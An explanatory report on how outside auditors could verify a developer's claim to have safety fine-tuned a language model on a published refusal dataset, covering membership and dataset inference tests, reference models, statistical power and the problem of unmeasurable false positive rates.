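# Verifying from the outside that an AI developer applied its claimed safety fine-tuning

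## What developers claim about safety fine-tuning, and what there is to verify

Safety fine-tuning is training that an AI developer gives a language model after the main training run so that it refuses harmful requests or handles them safely. Most companies that release a chat model say they have done this. Outsiders can test whether the model refuses harmful requests, but they seldom see the training data and can infer little about it from a refusal. An auditor (a regulator, a hired firm or an independent researcher) has to work from whatever the developer publishes or hands over.

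Claims about training data currently rest on trust and reputation, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They added that a developer reporting its own safety data could falsify the report. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) use "verification" to mean the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about how an AI system was built and how it behaves, and list verifying training data among the field's unsolved problems.

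### From base model to refusing assistant

The main training run produces a base model, which predicts how a text continues. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a run whose first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, academic papers and code. A base model asked how to forge a prescription may produce instructions or more questions of the same kind, because web text continues in both ways. Developers turn the base model into an assistant in stages. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents those stages unusually fully, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models.

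The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples that pair a request *x* with a written response *y*. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise log p(*y* | *x*), the log-probability of the response given the request. In a refusal dataset, the request is harmful or borderline and the response is the one the developer wants, often a short refusal. After enough examples, the model also declines requests that were not in the dataset. Many detection methods use a side effect of this step, which is that responses in the training data tend to end up with higher log-probabilities than similar responses that were not in it.

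Preference tuning comes next. The developer collects two responses to the same request, with one marked as better, and trains the model to widen the gap between their log-probabilities in favor of the better one. Lambert and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which measures that gap relative to the same gap in the model at the start of the stage. The better response is a refusal if the request is harmful, and a helpful answer if the request sounds dangerous but is harmless.

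In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert and colleagues gave rewards only where a program could check the answer, as in mathematics, so their last stage taught no refusals. Other developers use reinforcement learning more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning and that this reasoning helps them follow its safety policies. An auditor has less to search for when refusals are learned this way, because the developer has a list of requests and a grading rule but no fixed set of responses.

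### What developers disclose

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is among the more open developers. It released Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 with their data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Lambert and colleagues label three collections in the Tülu 3 data "Safety & Non-Compliance", and Olmo 3 draws on the same three.

| Collection | What it holds | Prompts in Tülu 3, supervised stage | Prompts in Olmo 3 Think 7B, supervised stage |
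|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | Requests that a model should or should not refuse, depending on context | 10,983 | 10,227 |
| WildJailbreak | Direct harmful requests, disguised ones ("jailbreaks") and harmless look-alikes | 50,000 | 41,100 |
| WildGuardMix | Direct and adversarial safety prompts | 50,000 | 38,315 |
| All supervised data | | 939,344 | 2,268,468 |

The descriptions of CoCoNot and WildJailbreak are based on *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). Safety data makes up about 12% of the supervised prompts in Tülu 3 and about 4% in Olmo 3. These figures count prompts, not responses. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept the safety prompts from Tülu 3 but used DeepSeek R1 to write new responses with reasoning attached. Two developers can therefore both truthfully say they trained on WildJailbreak even if they trained on different responses. An auditor who looked only for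 traces of the originally published responses might wrongly doubt a developer that had replaced them.

Few models are released with their training data. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, had public post-training data (data used after the main training run). In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) looked for models with open data from the main run through fine-tuning and chose two families, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, though Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin and Apertus as fully open.

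Closed developers describe their training in general terms. OpenAI devotes a few sentences of the GPT-6 Astra system card to data and training. It says the model learned from "diverse datasets" but names none, and it credits "new robustness safety training techniques" for the model's resistance to jailbreaks without describing the data behind them. OpenAI gives slightly more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the European Union's AI Act. Asked to list large public datasets, it names Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It names no refusal dataset, and the closest mention is the word "safety" in a list of purposes for which other models may generate training examples.

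Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is similarly brief about training. It describes a "proprietary mix" of web text, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by post-training meant to align the model's behavior with a published constitution. *Behold Mythos!*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, listed the preceding versions' training data and methods as undisclosed. However, Anthropic gives some outside testers versions of a model with and without harmlessness training. These testers can compare the versions' behavior, but they still depend on Anthropic's account of what was changed between them.

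Closed developers make claims about their safety fine-tuning. Before Astra's release, for example, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards included "training the model to more reliably refuse harmful cyber requests". An auditor can test whether the model refuses such requests, but can't verify the claim about training until OpenAI says which data it used, because testing whether a model was trained on certain data requires knowing which data to test for.

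### One claim, four parts

Suppose a developer makes the more specific claim that it fine-tuned its chat model on a published set of 20,000 refusal examples. Real developers make claims of this form. For example, *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports fine-tuning the small open model Moxin on the published Tülu 3 mixture, which includes CoCoNot. An auditor has four separate things to check in such a claim.

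1. The developer used the data at all. If it never trained on a single example, the announcement is simply false, and this is the lie that most tests have the best chance of catching.

2. The developer used all 20,000 examples, and gave them real weight. A company that trained on 2,000 of them could pass a test for any use at all; Choi and colleagues treat this kind of overstatement formally, as data subtraction. Even the full set may count for little. In a mixture the size of Tülu 3's it would be about 2% of the examples, and developers routinely repeat some data and thin out the rest. Lambert and colleagues turned 24 hard-coded prompts into 240 and took 50,000 problems from a mathematics collection of almost 22 million. Small omissions are probably beyond any affordable check: Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient one will almost certainly miss a lie about a few data points.

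3. The model learned the examples in fine-tuning. A published dataset sits on the web, where crawlers can collect it, and OpenAI puts the text in Astra's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens. A model might meet all 20,000 examples in a pile of that size without anyone having chosen them. Nor is the line between main training and fine-tuning sharp, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instruction data into a late part of their main run. Refusals also arrive from elsewhere. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the team that built WildJailbreak describes having to filter a general instruction mixture for stock phrases such as "I apologize, but", because ordinary chat data already contained refusals. Familiar refusal wording is thus weak evidence for any one dataset.

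4. The effect survives in the model that the public now uses. Later training can wear it down. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 93.1 on Lambert and colleagues' safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 87.2 after preference tuning and 85.5 at the end, even though the preference data contained safety prompts as well. Later training can also do the opposite. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 64.8 after the supervised stage and 68.8 at its first release, then 83.6 once Ettinger and colleagues had extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 on the same data. Products add a further layer. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company explains that the two are one underlying model and that Fable carries stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so a blocked request in Fable need not owe anything to fine-tuning.

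Either of these parts can be true without the other, since a model may refuse well without having been trained on the 20,000 examples, or refuse badly after being trained on all of them.

### Who gains from a wrong answer

Most methods for finding training data grew out of privacy research and copyright disputes, where the developer would rather the test found nothing. For example, a novelist who suspects that a company trained on her books may look for traces of them in its model if the company denies it or stays silent. The basic technique, membership inference, tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers still call it an "attack", which implies that the person running the test is the developer's opponent.

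The developer wants the test to find the refusal dataset, whereas the company in the novelist's case wants it to find nothing. A dishonest developer wants a positive result most of all. A false positive, where the test finds data the developer did not use, would burden an innocent company in the novelist's case, but here it certifies an untrue safety claim. A false negative, where the test misses data the developer did use, would clear a company that used the novelist's work, but here it casts doubt on an honest developer. An auditor therefore cannot simply adopt a test along with the error rates its inventors thought acceptable.

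Choi and colleagues define a sound check as one that accepts an honest account of the training with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and rejects a false one with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δ's are well below one half. They assume that a developer lies only when it expects to get away with it. That assumption seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to lose, and if it holds, even an imperfect check may deter some lies.

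The reversal also changes what each side is likely to do before the test. A company hiding its use of novels has reason to remove the traces, whereas a developer that overclaims its fine-tuning has reason to plant them. It knows the 20,000 published texts as well as the auditor does, and could train on them briefly the week before the audit. An honest developer has reason to help the auditor and might hand over the base model or the checkpoints, which a company fighting a lawsuit would resist.

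### How to read a test result

A typical test computes a score from the model and compares it with a threshold. Shi and colleagues define membership inference this way for single texts, and assume that the tester can see the model's probabilities but not its weights. For the 20,000 refusals, the score might be how much more probability the model assigns to the published responses than to newly written ones of the same kind.

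The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the developer did not train on the set. Rejecting it supports the developer's claim, but failing to reject it does not show that the developer lied, because the test may be too weak to detect the training.

Suppose the auditor has ten comparison models and knows how each was made. The five that were not trained on the set score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. The five that were trained on it score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The auditor passes any model that scores 7 or more.

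- The false positive rate is the share of untrained models that pass: one in five, or 20%.
- The true positive rate is the share of trained models that pass: three in five, or 60%. Statistical power is the same quantity seen from the planning side, the chance that the test will detect use that really occurred.
- The AUC (area under the curve) sums up all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a trained model picked at random outscores an untrained one picked at random. That happens in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect separation.

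Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false positive but lowers the power to 40%. AUC doesn't show this tradeoff, so a test with a good AUC may still have little power at the low false positive rates a certifier would want. For single texts, even the AUC is often poor. The best of the 18 methods that Shi and colleagues tried on the OLMo 2 models averaged 0.68.

The developer's own model scores 9. The p-value is the probability of a score at least that high if the null hypothesis is true. None of the five models without the claimed training reached 9, but the usual convention adds the tested model to the count, which gives (0 + 1)/(5 + 1), or about 0.17. This is the smallest value that five comparison models can give. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 comparison models, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99, each of which somebody has to train.

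A p-value is also not the probability that the claim is false, which depends on how many developers lie. If the threshold of 7 is applied to 100 developers, 90 of them honest, then on average 54 honest and 2 dishonest developers pass, while 36 honest ones fail. If only 50 are honest, an average of 30 honest and 10 dishonest developers pass the same test, so a quarter of the certificates are false.

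### Five views on how to check

One view is that statistical tests on the finished model are enough to show that the developer used the data. Another is that somebody must plant random marks in the dataset before training, so that an auditor can calculate how often chance alone would produce a match. Some researchers would accept only a record of the training run, which an auditor can check against the finished model. Others would rely on inspectors with access to the company's files and on legal penalties for false statements. A final view is that the auditor should set the training data aside and test how the model behaves.

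## The view that tests on the finished model can show which data was used

Training a model on a text usually raises the probability the model assigns to that text, and an auditor with access to the model can measure that probability without seeing the developer's files. On this view, such measurements are enough to confirm that a developer used a refusal dataset. One text provides little evidence, but if the developer claims to have trained on 20,000 examples, the auditor can combine the evidence from all of them.

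The auditor can also get more evidence than a novelist suing an AI company, because a developer that wants its claim confirmed can supply exact log-probabilities, the base model and a second model fine-tuned without the refusals.

### The likelihood-ratio test

An auditor can test one of the 20,000 examples, a request *x* with a refusal *y*, by computing *s*, the average log-probability per token that the finished model gives to *y* after *x*. The auditor should score only the refusal, because developers usually compute the training loss on the response alone, as Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. A high *s* could mean that the developer trained on the example, or that the refusal is easy to predict, since almost any chat model gives a high probability to "I can't help with that."

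Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, separated these explanations by imagining two groups of models, one trained with the example and the other trained in the same way without it. The auditor compares how probable the observed score is in each group:

Λ(*s*) = p(*s* | trained with the example) / p(*s* | trained without it)

If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the developer used the example. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on *s* catches more trained examples at the same false positive rate. Carlini and colleagues estimated the two probabilities by training many "shadow models" on random subsets of the data. They fitted one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the example and another to the scores from models trained without it. They called the method the likelihood ratio attack,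 or LiRA.

Suppose that shadow models trained without the refusal score −1.20 on average, that those trained with it score −1.10, and that both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. The developer's model scores −1.12. This is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean of the trained group and 1.6 above the mean of the untrained group, so

Λ = exp(−0.4²/2) / exp(−1.6²/2) = exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3

The score is 3.3 times as probable if the developer used the example as it is if the developer did not. Often the auditor has no models trained with the example. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes the offline version of LiRA for this case. It uses only models trained without the example and measures how unusual the score would be among them. A score at least 1.6 standard deviations above their mean occurs by chance about 5% of the time.

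Comparison with other models matters most when false positives must be rare. Carlini and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, which labels anything with a low loss (a high probability) as training data. On an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time overall but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable. At low false positive rates, LiRA caught about ten times as many training examples as earlier methods. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still describes it as widely regarded as the best method at those rates for testers who see only a model's outputs.

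Few auditors can afford to train dozens of shadow versions of a large language model. They usually make do with one reference model and subtract:

*r* = log p(*y* | *x*) under the target model − log p(*y* | *x*) under the reference model

This reference ratio is a form of LiRA that takes little compute. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that offline LiRA ranks texts in the same order as *r* if it uses one reference model and assumes that scores vary by the same amount for every text.

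The base model is the obvious reference for a claim about fine-tuning. If a web crawler had already collected the refusal dataset for the main training run, the effect would be present in both the base and finished models and should largely cancel when they are compared, leaving what the model learned afterwards. A better reference would be a copy of the base model fine-tuned in the same way but without the refusals. This would require paying for a second fine-tuning run, but not for a second main run.

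### From one example to a collection

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed dataset inference for language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*, with copyright disputes in mind. The tester needs the suspect texts and a comparison set from the same source that the developer cannot have used, such as an author's unpublished drafts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split both sets into two parts, A and B.
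2. Compute many different membership scores for every text in part A.
3. Fit a linear model that gives most weight to the scores that best separate the suspect texts from the comparison texts.
4. Apply those weights to part B, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts score more like training data than the comparison texts do.

Keeping part B for the last step prevents the tester from choosing weights that fit chance differences in the texts under test. Maini and colleagues tried the procedure on the Pythia models, whose training data (the Pile) is public and comes with unused texts from the same sources. With 1,000 texts, they got p-values below 0.1 for every subset of the Pile. When they compared two sets of unused texts, the p-values were always above 0.5. But a cutoff of 0.1 would be lenient for a certifier, since up to one in ten false claims could pass.

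An audit of refusal data would also need a comparison set. To create one, the dataset's makers could write more examples than they planned to publish and hold back a random portion.

Pooling works because chance differences between texts average out. Suppose the auditor pairs each suspect text with a comparison text and takes the difference in their scores. Let *d* be the average difference divided by its standard deviation. The number of pairs needed is then roughly

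*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) / *d*)²

where *z*₁ depends on the false positive rate and *z*₂ on the power. For a one-sided test with a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *z*₂ is 0.842, so *n* is about 6.2/*d*². Halving *d* quadruples the number of pairs.

### The OLMo 2 twin study

In October 2026 Banaei and colleagues published an unusually well-controlled measurement of *d*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model that Ai2 trained on 4 trillion tokens in its main run and then on 50 billion in a "mid-training" stage. Ai2 had released the checkpoint from the start of that stage, the data in its original order and the resulting model. The researchers repeated the stage from the same checkpoint, with the same random seed and data order, but replaced about 0.2% of the training chunks with their own documents. Ai2's model served as the control, because its training data was otherwise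 identical.

They chose 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The two documents in a pair matched in source, length and difficulty for the model, and a coin flip decided which one went into training. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and a search of the earlier training data found no copy of either document.

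One exposure to a document had a small and fairly consistent effect. Compared with the control, the new model's log-probability per token rose by an average of 0.0221 more for the inserted documents than for their partners, making each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document had the larger rise in 85.4% of pairs. But the size of the effect varied a great deal between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so *d* (the mean divided by the standard deviation) was 0.71.

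That variation makes single documents hard to classify. With the control as reference, the AUC was 0.767, but a threshold with a 1% false positive rate detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be false positives. Banaei and colleagues raised the detection rate to 8.8% by dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise, and to 31.4% by also setting a separate threshold for each kind of document.

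Collections were much easier. The table gives results for the plain reference ratio, or for the plain log-probability where there was no reference model.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's run with the same seed | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Ai2's run with the same data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
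| None | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

Only people running an experiment like this one would have the reference in the first row. The second row corresponds roughly to a developer that repeats its fine-tuning without the refusals, and the third to a developer that hands over only the base model. Banaei and colleagues conclude that a claim that a developer used a whole corpus is "well supported by a few dozen documents".

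They also put both models through OLMo 2's full post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, 70% of the average effect remained, and after preference tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% did. But the effect became more variable and *d* fell to 0.55, so by the formula above the test would need about 21 pairs instead of 13. Repetition made documents easier to detect. Among arXiv papers, the share detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. This should help auditors of fine-tuning data, because developers often train on it more than once, as OLMo 2's developers did with two passes in the supervised stage.

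The documents were all inserted during mid-training, and none was refusal data, so the study doesn't show how well traces of safety fine-tuning survive. It covered only one small model. Banaei and colleagues added the collection-level and post-training analyses after fixing their original plan, and describe both as exploratory. The figure of 13 also depends on matched pairs, because training on some arXiv papers raised the scores of others too.

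### Tests without a reference model

OLMo-Detect, which Shi and colleagues also published in October 2026, is less encouraging. Of its 18 methods, 15 were unsupervised and 3 were supervised, meaning they learn from texts already known to be in or out of the training data. The best method of each kind had an average AUC of 0.68. The best unsupervised method, which was also one of the simplest, compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how far a standard program can compress that text. The best supervised method's AUC fell to 0.61 on kinds of text it had not learned from, which is a problem for an auditor who has no labeled refusals to train it on.

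The average AUC across the unsupervised methods was 0.55 for data from the main run, 0.64 for mid-training data and 0.58 for post-training data. Shi and colleagues attribute the higher mid-training score to collections of mathematics problems, which were far easier to detect than any other data at any stage. Their post-training data came from five sources. The scores below are averages over the methods that did reasonably well overall.

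| Post-training source | Stage | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Aya (multilingual instructions) | Supervised | 0.59 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | Supervised | 0.62 |
| UF-WildChat | Preference tuning | 0.50 |
| CoT-GSM8K (mathematics) | Reinforcement learning | 0.90 |
| CoT-MATH (mathematics) | Reinforcement learning | 0.74 |

None of this is refusal data, and the benchmark omits all three of Tülu 3's safety collections.

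These results are compatible with the twin study. None of the 15 unsupervised methods compares the model with an earlier version of itself, and Banaei and colleagues scored no higher than 0.566 without that comparison. Even a weak score can be useful when applied to a collection of examples. If the scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.31, so an auditor would need nearly 70 pairs. For the preference data, where the AUC was 0.50, no number of pairs would help.

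### Why fine-tuning data is easier to detect

Fine-tuning usually uses far less data than the main training run, often in several passes, and it comes last. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that it leaves correspondingly strong traces. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compared the fine-tuned model with the base model only on tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess was wrong. They divided the total rise in log-probability on these tokens by the total fall. A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it, so the increase is largest for tokens the model gets wrong.

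Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on news articles and caught 99.0% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate. With the smaller GPT-2-XL, one pass over the data was enough to catch 54.1%, and three passes raised this to 90.2%. The result depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones, the share caught fell to 17.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2. An auditor who failed to find the refusal examples would therefore need to know whether the developer had used LoRA before suspecting a lie.

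Other methods gave results between these extremes. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models over short runs of tokens instead of whole texts. Across eleven datasets, this method identified an average of 14.6% of training texts at a 1% false positive rate, against 5.2% for the best earlier method. Lu and colleagues put similar examples in the prompt and measured how much they raised the probability of the response, which rose only slightly if the model had trained on that response. At the same false positive rate, they identified 51.8% of the training texts in a set of news summaries.

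Refusals are often shorter than the texts in these experiments, and the unused texts that Ilić and colleagues wrongly flagged were also short, averaging 94 tokens against 363 for unused texts in general. An auditor should therefore compare refusals only with other refusals of similar length. Refusals are also a small part of a large training mixture, whereas the experiments fine-tuned each model on one modest dataset.

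Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic conditions in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, using the released Tülu 3 8B model and data from its actual supervised mixture, which also contains the three safety collections. With the base model as reference, the AUC was 0.68 for Aya and 0.66 for WildChat. A more elaborate method that trains the model further to reproduce the suspect texts did about equally well. These figures are far below the laboratory results, and they are probably the best available guide to what an auditor of refusal data would find.

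An auditor may also need to distinguish a dataset's published responses from replacements like those in Olmo 3. Yin and colleagues gave two AI systems the same prompts, trained a model on one system's responses, and tested whether they could distinguish those responses from the other system's. Their elaborate method reached an AUC of 0.98 when the training responses came from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.85 when they came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, they trained the model only on those responses, so the scores would probably be lower for a model trained on a real mixture of data.

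### Preference and reinforcement-learning data

Later training stages raise the probability of a written refusal less directly than supervised fine-tuning does, or not at all. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) presents a membership test for preference data and argues that DPO fits the particular examples more closely than PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Refusals taught through DPO should therefore be easier to find than those taught through PPO. But the preference data in OLMo-Detect was undetectable, possibly because developers change the model much less at this stage. In OLMo 2's recipe, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 12 times smaller for preference tuning than for supervised fine-tuning, and 60 times smaller for reinforcement learning.

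The evidence on reinforcement learning is worse for this view. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen2-7B that included 64 test problems among 640 training prompts and held out another 64. After supervised training on the problems and their solutions, the gap in log-probability between used and unused solutions was 0.16. After reinforcement learning on the same data, it was below 0.01. The reward depended on whether the model's own answer was correct, not on the written solution, so training did not specifically favor making that solution more probable. The same would apply if a developer rewarded a model for any suitable refusal.

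The high scores for mathematics in OLMo-Detect may not contradict this, because OLMo 2 had also trained on GSM8K problems in mid-training. The traces that Shi and colleagues found may come from that stage.

### How many of the 20,000 examples to score

The developer in the earlier example says it fine-tuned its model on 20,000 published refusal examples. The table assumes that it did so in supervised fine-tuning, that it provides log-probabilities, and that the dataset's makers held back some examples at random. No study has measured *d* for refusals, so the table uses values from other data. The figures in the last two columns, and all those for Tülu 3, are calculated from the formula above.

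| Source of the assumed effect | *d* | Pairs for 5% false positives, 80% power | Pairs for 1% false positives, 95% power | Pairs for 5% and 80% if the developer used a tenth of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin study, retrained reference | 0.68 | 14 | 35 | about 1,300 |
| Tülu 3 mixture, base model as reference | about 0.44 | 32 | about 80 | about 3,200 |
| Twin study, published checkpoint | 0.27 | 87 | about 220 | about 8,700 |

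If the developer used the whole set, the auditor would need to score between a few dozen and a few hundred of the 20,000 published examples, along with an equal number of held-back ones. The held-back examples are scarce because the auditor can't reuse them with confidence once a developer has seen them.

Short refusals could raise the number of pairs an auditor needs. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of long arXiv papers, the AUC fell from 0.726 to 0.587. At an AUC of 0.587, an auditor would need nearly 130 pairs, even with the study's near-perfect reference model.

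Similar wording is also a problem, because the formula assumes that each pair provides separate evidence. If the differences for any two pairs have correlation ρ, then *n* pairs provide only as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent pairs. With a correlation of just 0.01, 220 pairs are equivalent to about 69 independent ones, and adding more pairs can never raise that number above 100. The auditor should choose refusals that differ in topic and wording, and should ask for a better reference model before asking for more examples.

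Without log-probabilities, the auditor needs methods that use only the model's text. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), Hallinan, Jung and colleagues gave models the start of a document and measured how much of the rest the models reproduced. They found that this test worked less well on newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o than on older ones. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a test for collections of data. The auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and measures how much its answers to the rest change. Developers that keep their weights private would have to permit the extra training.

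Partial use is the hardest case. If the developer trained on only 2,000 of the 20,000 examples, the average effect falls to about a tenth and the number of pairs needed rises about a hundredfold. With the weakest reference in the table and 87 pairs, such a developer would pass only about 8% of the time, barely more often than one that used none of the examples. With 8,700 pairs it would pass 80% of the time, because the test detects any use at all. Scoring more pairs therefore makes it easier for a developer that used a tenth of the data to pass as one that used all of it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports a method that works except when the developer used fewer than half of the texts. That method might suit an auditor better, because a developer that used only a tenth of the data would be unlikely to pass.

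To check that the developer used the full set, the auditor would have to measure the size of the effect and compare it with the size expected from full use. Telling 90% use from 100% takes about as many pairs as telling 10% from none, which is at least about 1,300 by the figures above. Somebody would also have to train a model on all 20,000 examples, with the developer's own recipe, to find out what effect size to expect.

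## The view that such tests cannot prove it: the problem of false positives

An auditor who scores a few dozen pairs of refusals and reports a 5% false positive rate assumes that this rate is accurate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that an outsider testing a large commercial model cannot know whether it is. They had copyright lawsuits in mind, but their argument also applies to safety claims.

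### A rate that outsiders cannot measure

The argument has four steps:

1. A high score is evidence of training only if a model trained without the data would rarely score as high.
2. Putting a number on "rarely" requires knowing how the developer's model would have scored on the same texts if the developer had left them out and changed nothing else.
3. That model does not exist. To build it, an outsider would need the rest of the training data, the exact procedure and enough money to repeat the run.
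4. Without it, the outsider cannot put an upper limit on the false positive rate, and a skeptic can always reply that the model would have scored this way anyway.

Zhang and colleagues define the missing model with a thought experiment. A developer has collected a dataset *D* that includes the target data *x*. It flips a coin and trains either on all of *D* or on *D*₀, which is *D* with *x* removed. The false positive rate is then

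FPR = Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S*], where *f* comes from training on *D*₀

Here *T* is the test score, *S* is the range of scores that counts as a positive result, and the probability is over random variation between training runs. Under this definition, the texts are fixed and the model varies, but an outsider has only one model and can vary only the texts.

These can differ greatly. Suppose that models trained without *x* have a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on chance events in training, while their loss on every other unused text is 1. The auditor counts any loss below 0.5 as a positive. Testing this rule on thousands of other unused texts would produce no false positives, yet the false positive rate for *x* is 50%. Averaging over 20,000 refusals reduces the effect of chance low losses on single texts, but it doesn't rule out a model having a low loss on the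 whole collection for some other reason.

### Comparison texts in place of a comparison model

Most methods compare the suspect texts with texts that the developer cannot have used. Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each of the usual ways of choosing the comparison texts.

The simplest comparison texts are ones written after the developer collected its data. WikiMIA, a dataset for evaluating membership tests, compares Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with those about events after 2023. A model may give the older pages a higher probability because it learned about the events from other sources. Refusals also change over time, because new jailbreaks appear and developers adjust the tone of their models' refusals.

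Some researchers narrow the gap, for example by comparing arXiv papers from the last month before the data cutoff with papers from the month after. This makes the two groups much more alike, but the method works only for texts published just before the cutoff. Cutoff dates are also unreliable, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include later material. The test may have little statistical power as well, because if the developer downloaded its arXiv papers a year before the official cutoff, it trained on neither group.

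The remaining option is to use texts that the author held back, such as the unpublished drafts that Maini and colleagues suggested for dataset inference. A finished article usually differs from its drafts in quality and structure, which can affect the scores. Zhang and colleagues also raise a more fundamental objection, which would apply even if the author had chosen at random which version to publish.

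Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" equally likely. A company later trains a model on Wikipedia, with every excerpt from her novels removed. The model will still give the published text a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the books. The error arises because only the published version influences what other people write. Measuring the false positive rate correctly would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne across the web and retraining the model.

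Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence, namely random marks planted in the data before publication and long passages that a model reproduces word for word.

### How large the errors can be

Differences between the two groups of texts can account for all of a test's apparent success. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, demonstrated this with "blind" classifiers, which use only the texts and never query a model. Such a classifier cannot detect training at all. It nevertheless beat the best published membership test on each of the eight collections they examined, including these four:

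| Collection | False positive rate | Training texts caught by best published test | Training texts caught by blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, looking for dates in the text caught 52.3%. LAION-MI's captions had been filtered until the two groups were hard to tell apart on average, but some captions were still unusual enough to reveal their group. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a tag used for submissions to a computer-vision conference.

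A mismatch can also hide training. Shi and colleagues made a second version of OLMo-Detect in which they drew the training texts at random instead of matching them to the unused texts in quality, date and vocabulary. The AUC of individual methods changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC of the plain probability score rose by 0.29, while that of the compression-based score, which had done best on matched texts, fell by 0.31. An auditor therefore can't correct for a mismatch by subtracting a fixed amount from the AUC.

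The twin study of OLMo 2 measured something close to the Harry Potter effect in a real training run. About 90% of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv papers. Other arXiv papers, which they never inserted, also became more probable, an effect they call spillover. The log-probability of these papers rose by an average of 0.0421 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). A paper inserted once gained only another 0.0232, so almost two-thirds of its gain would have appeared even if it had not been inserted.

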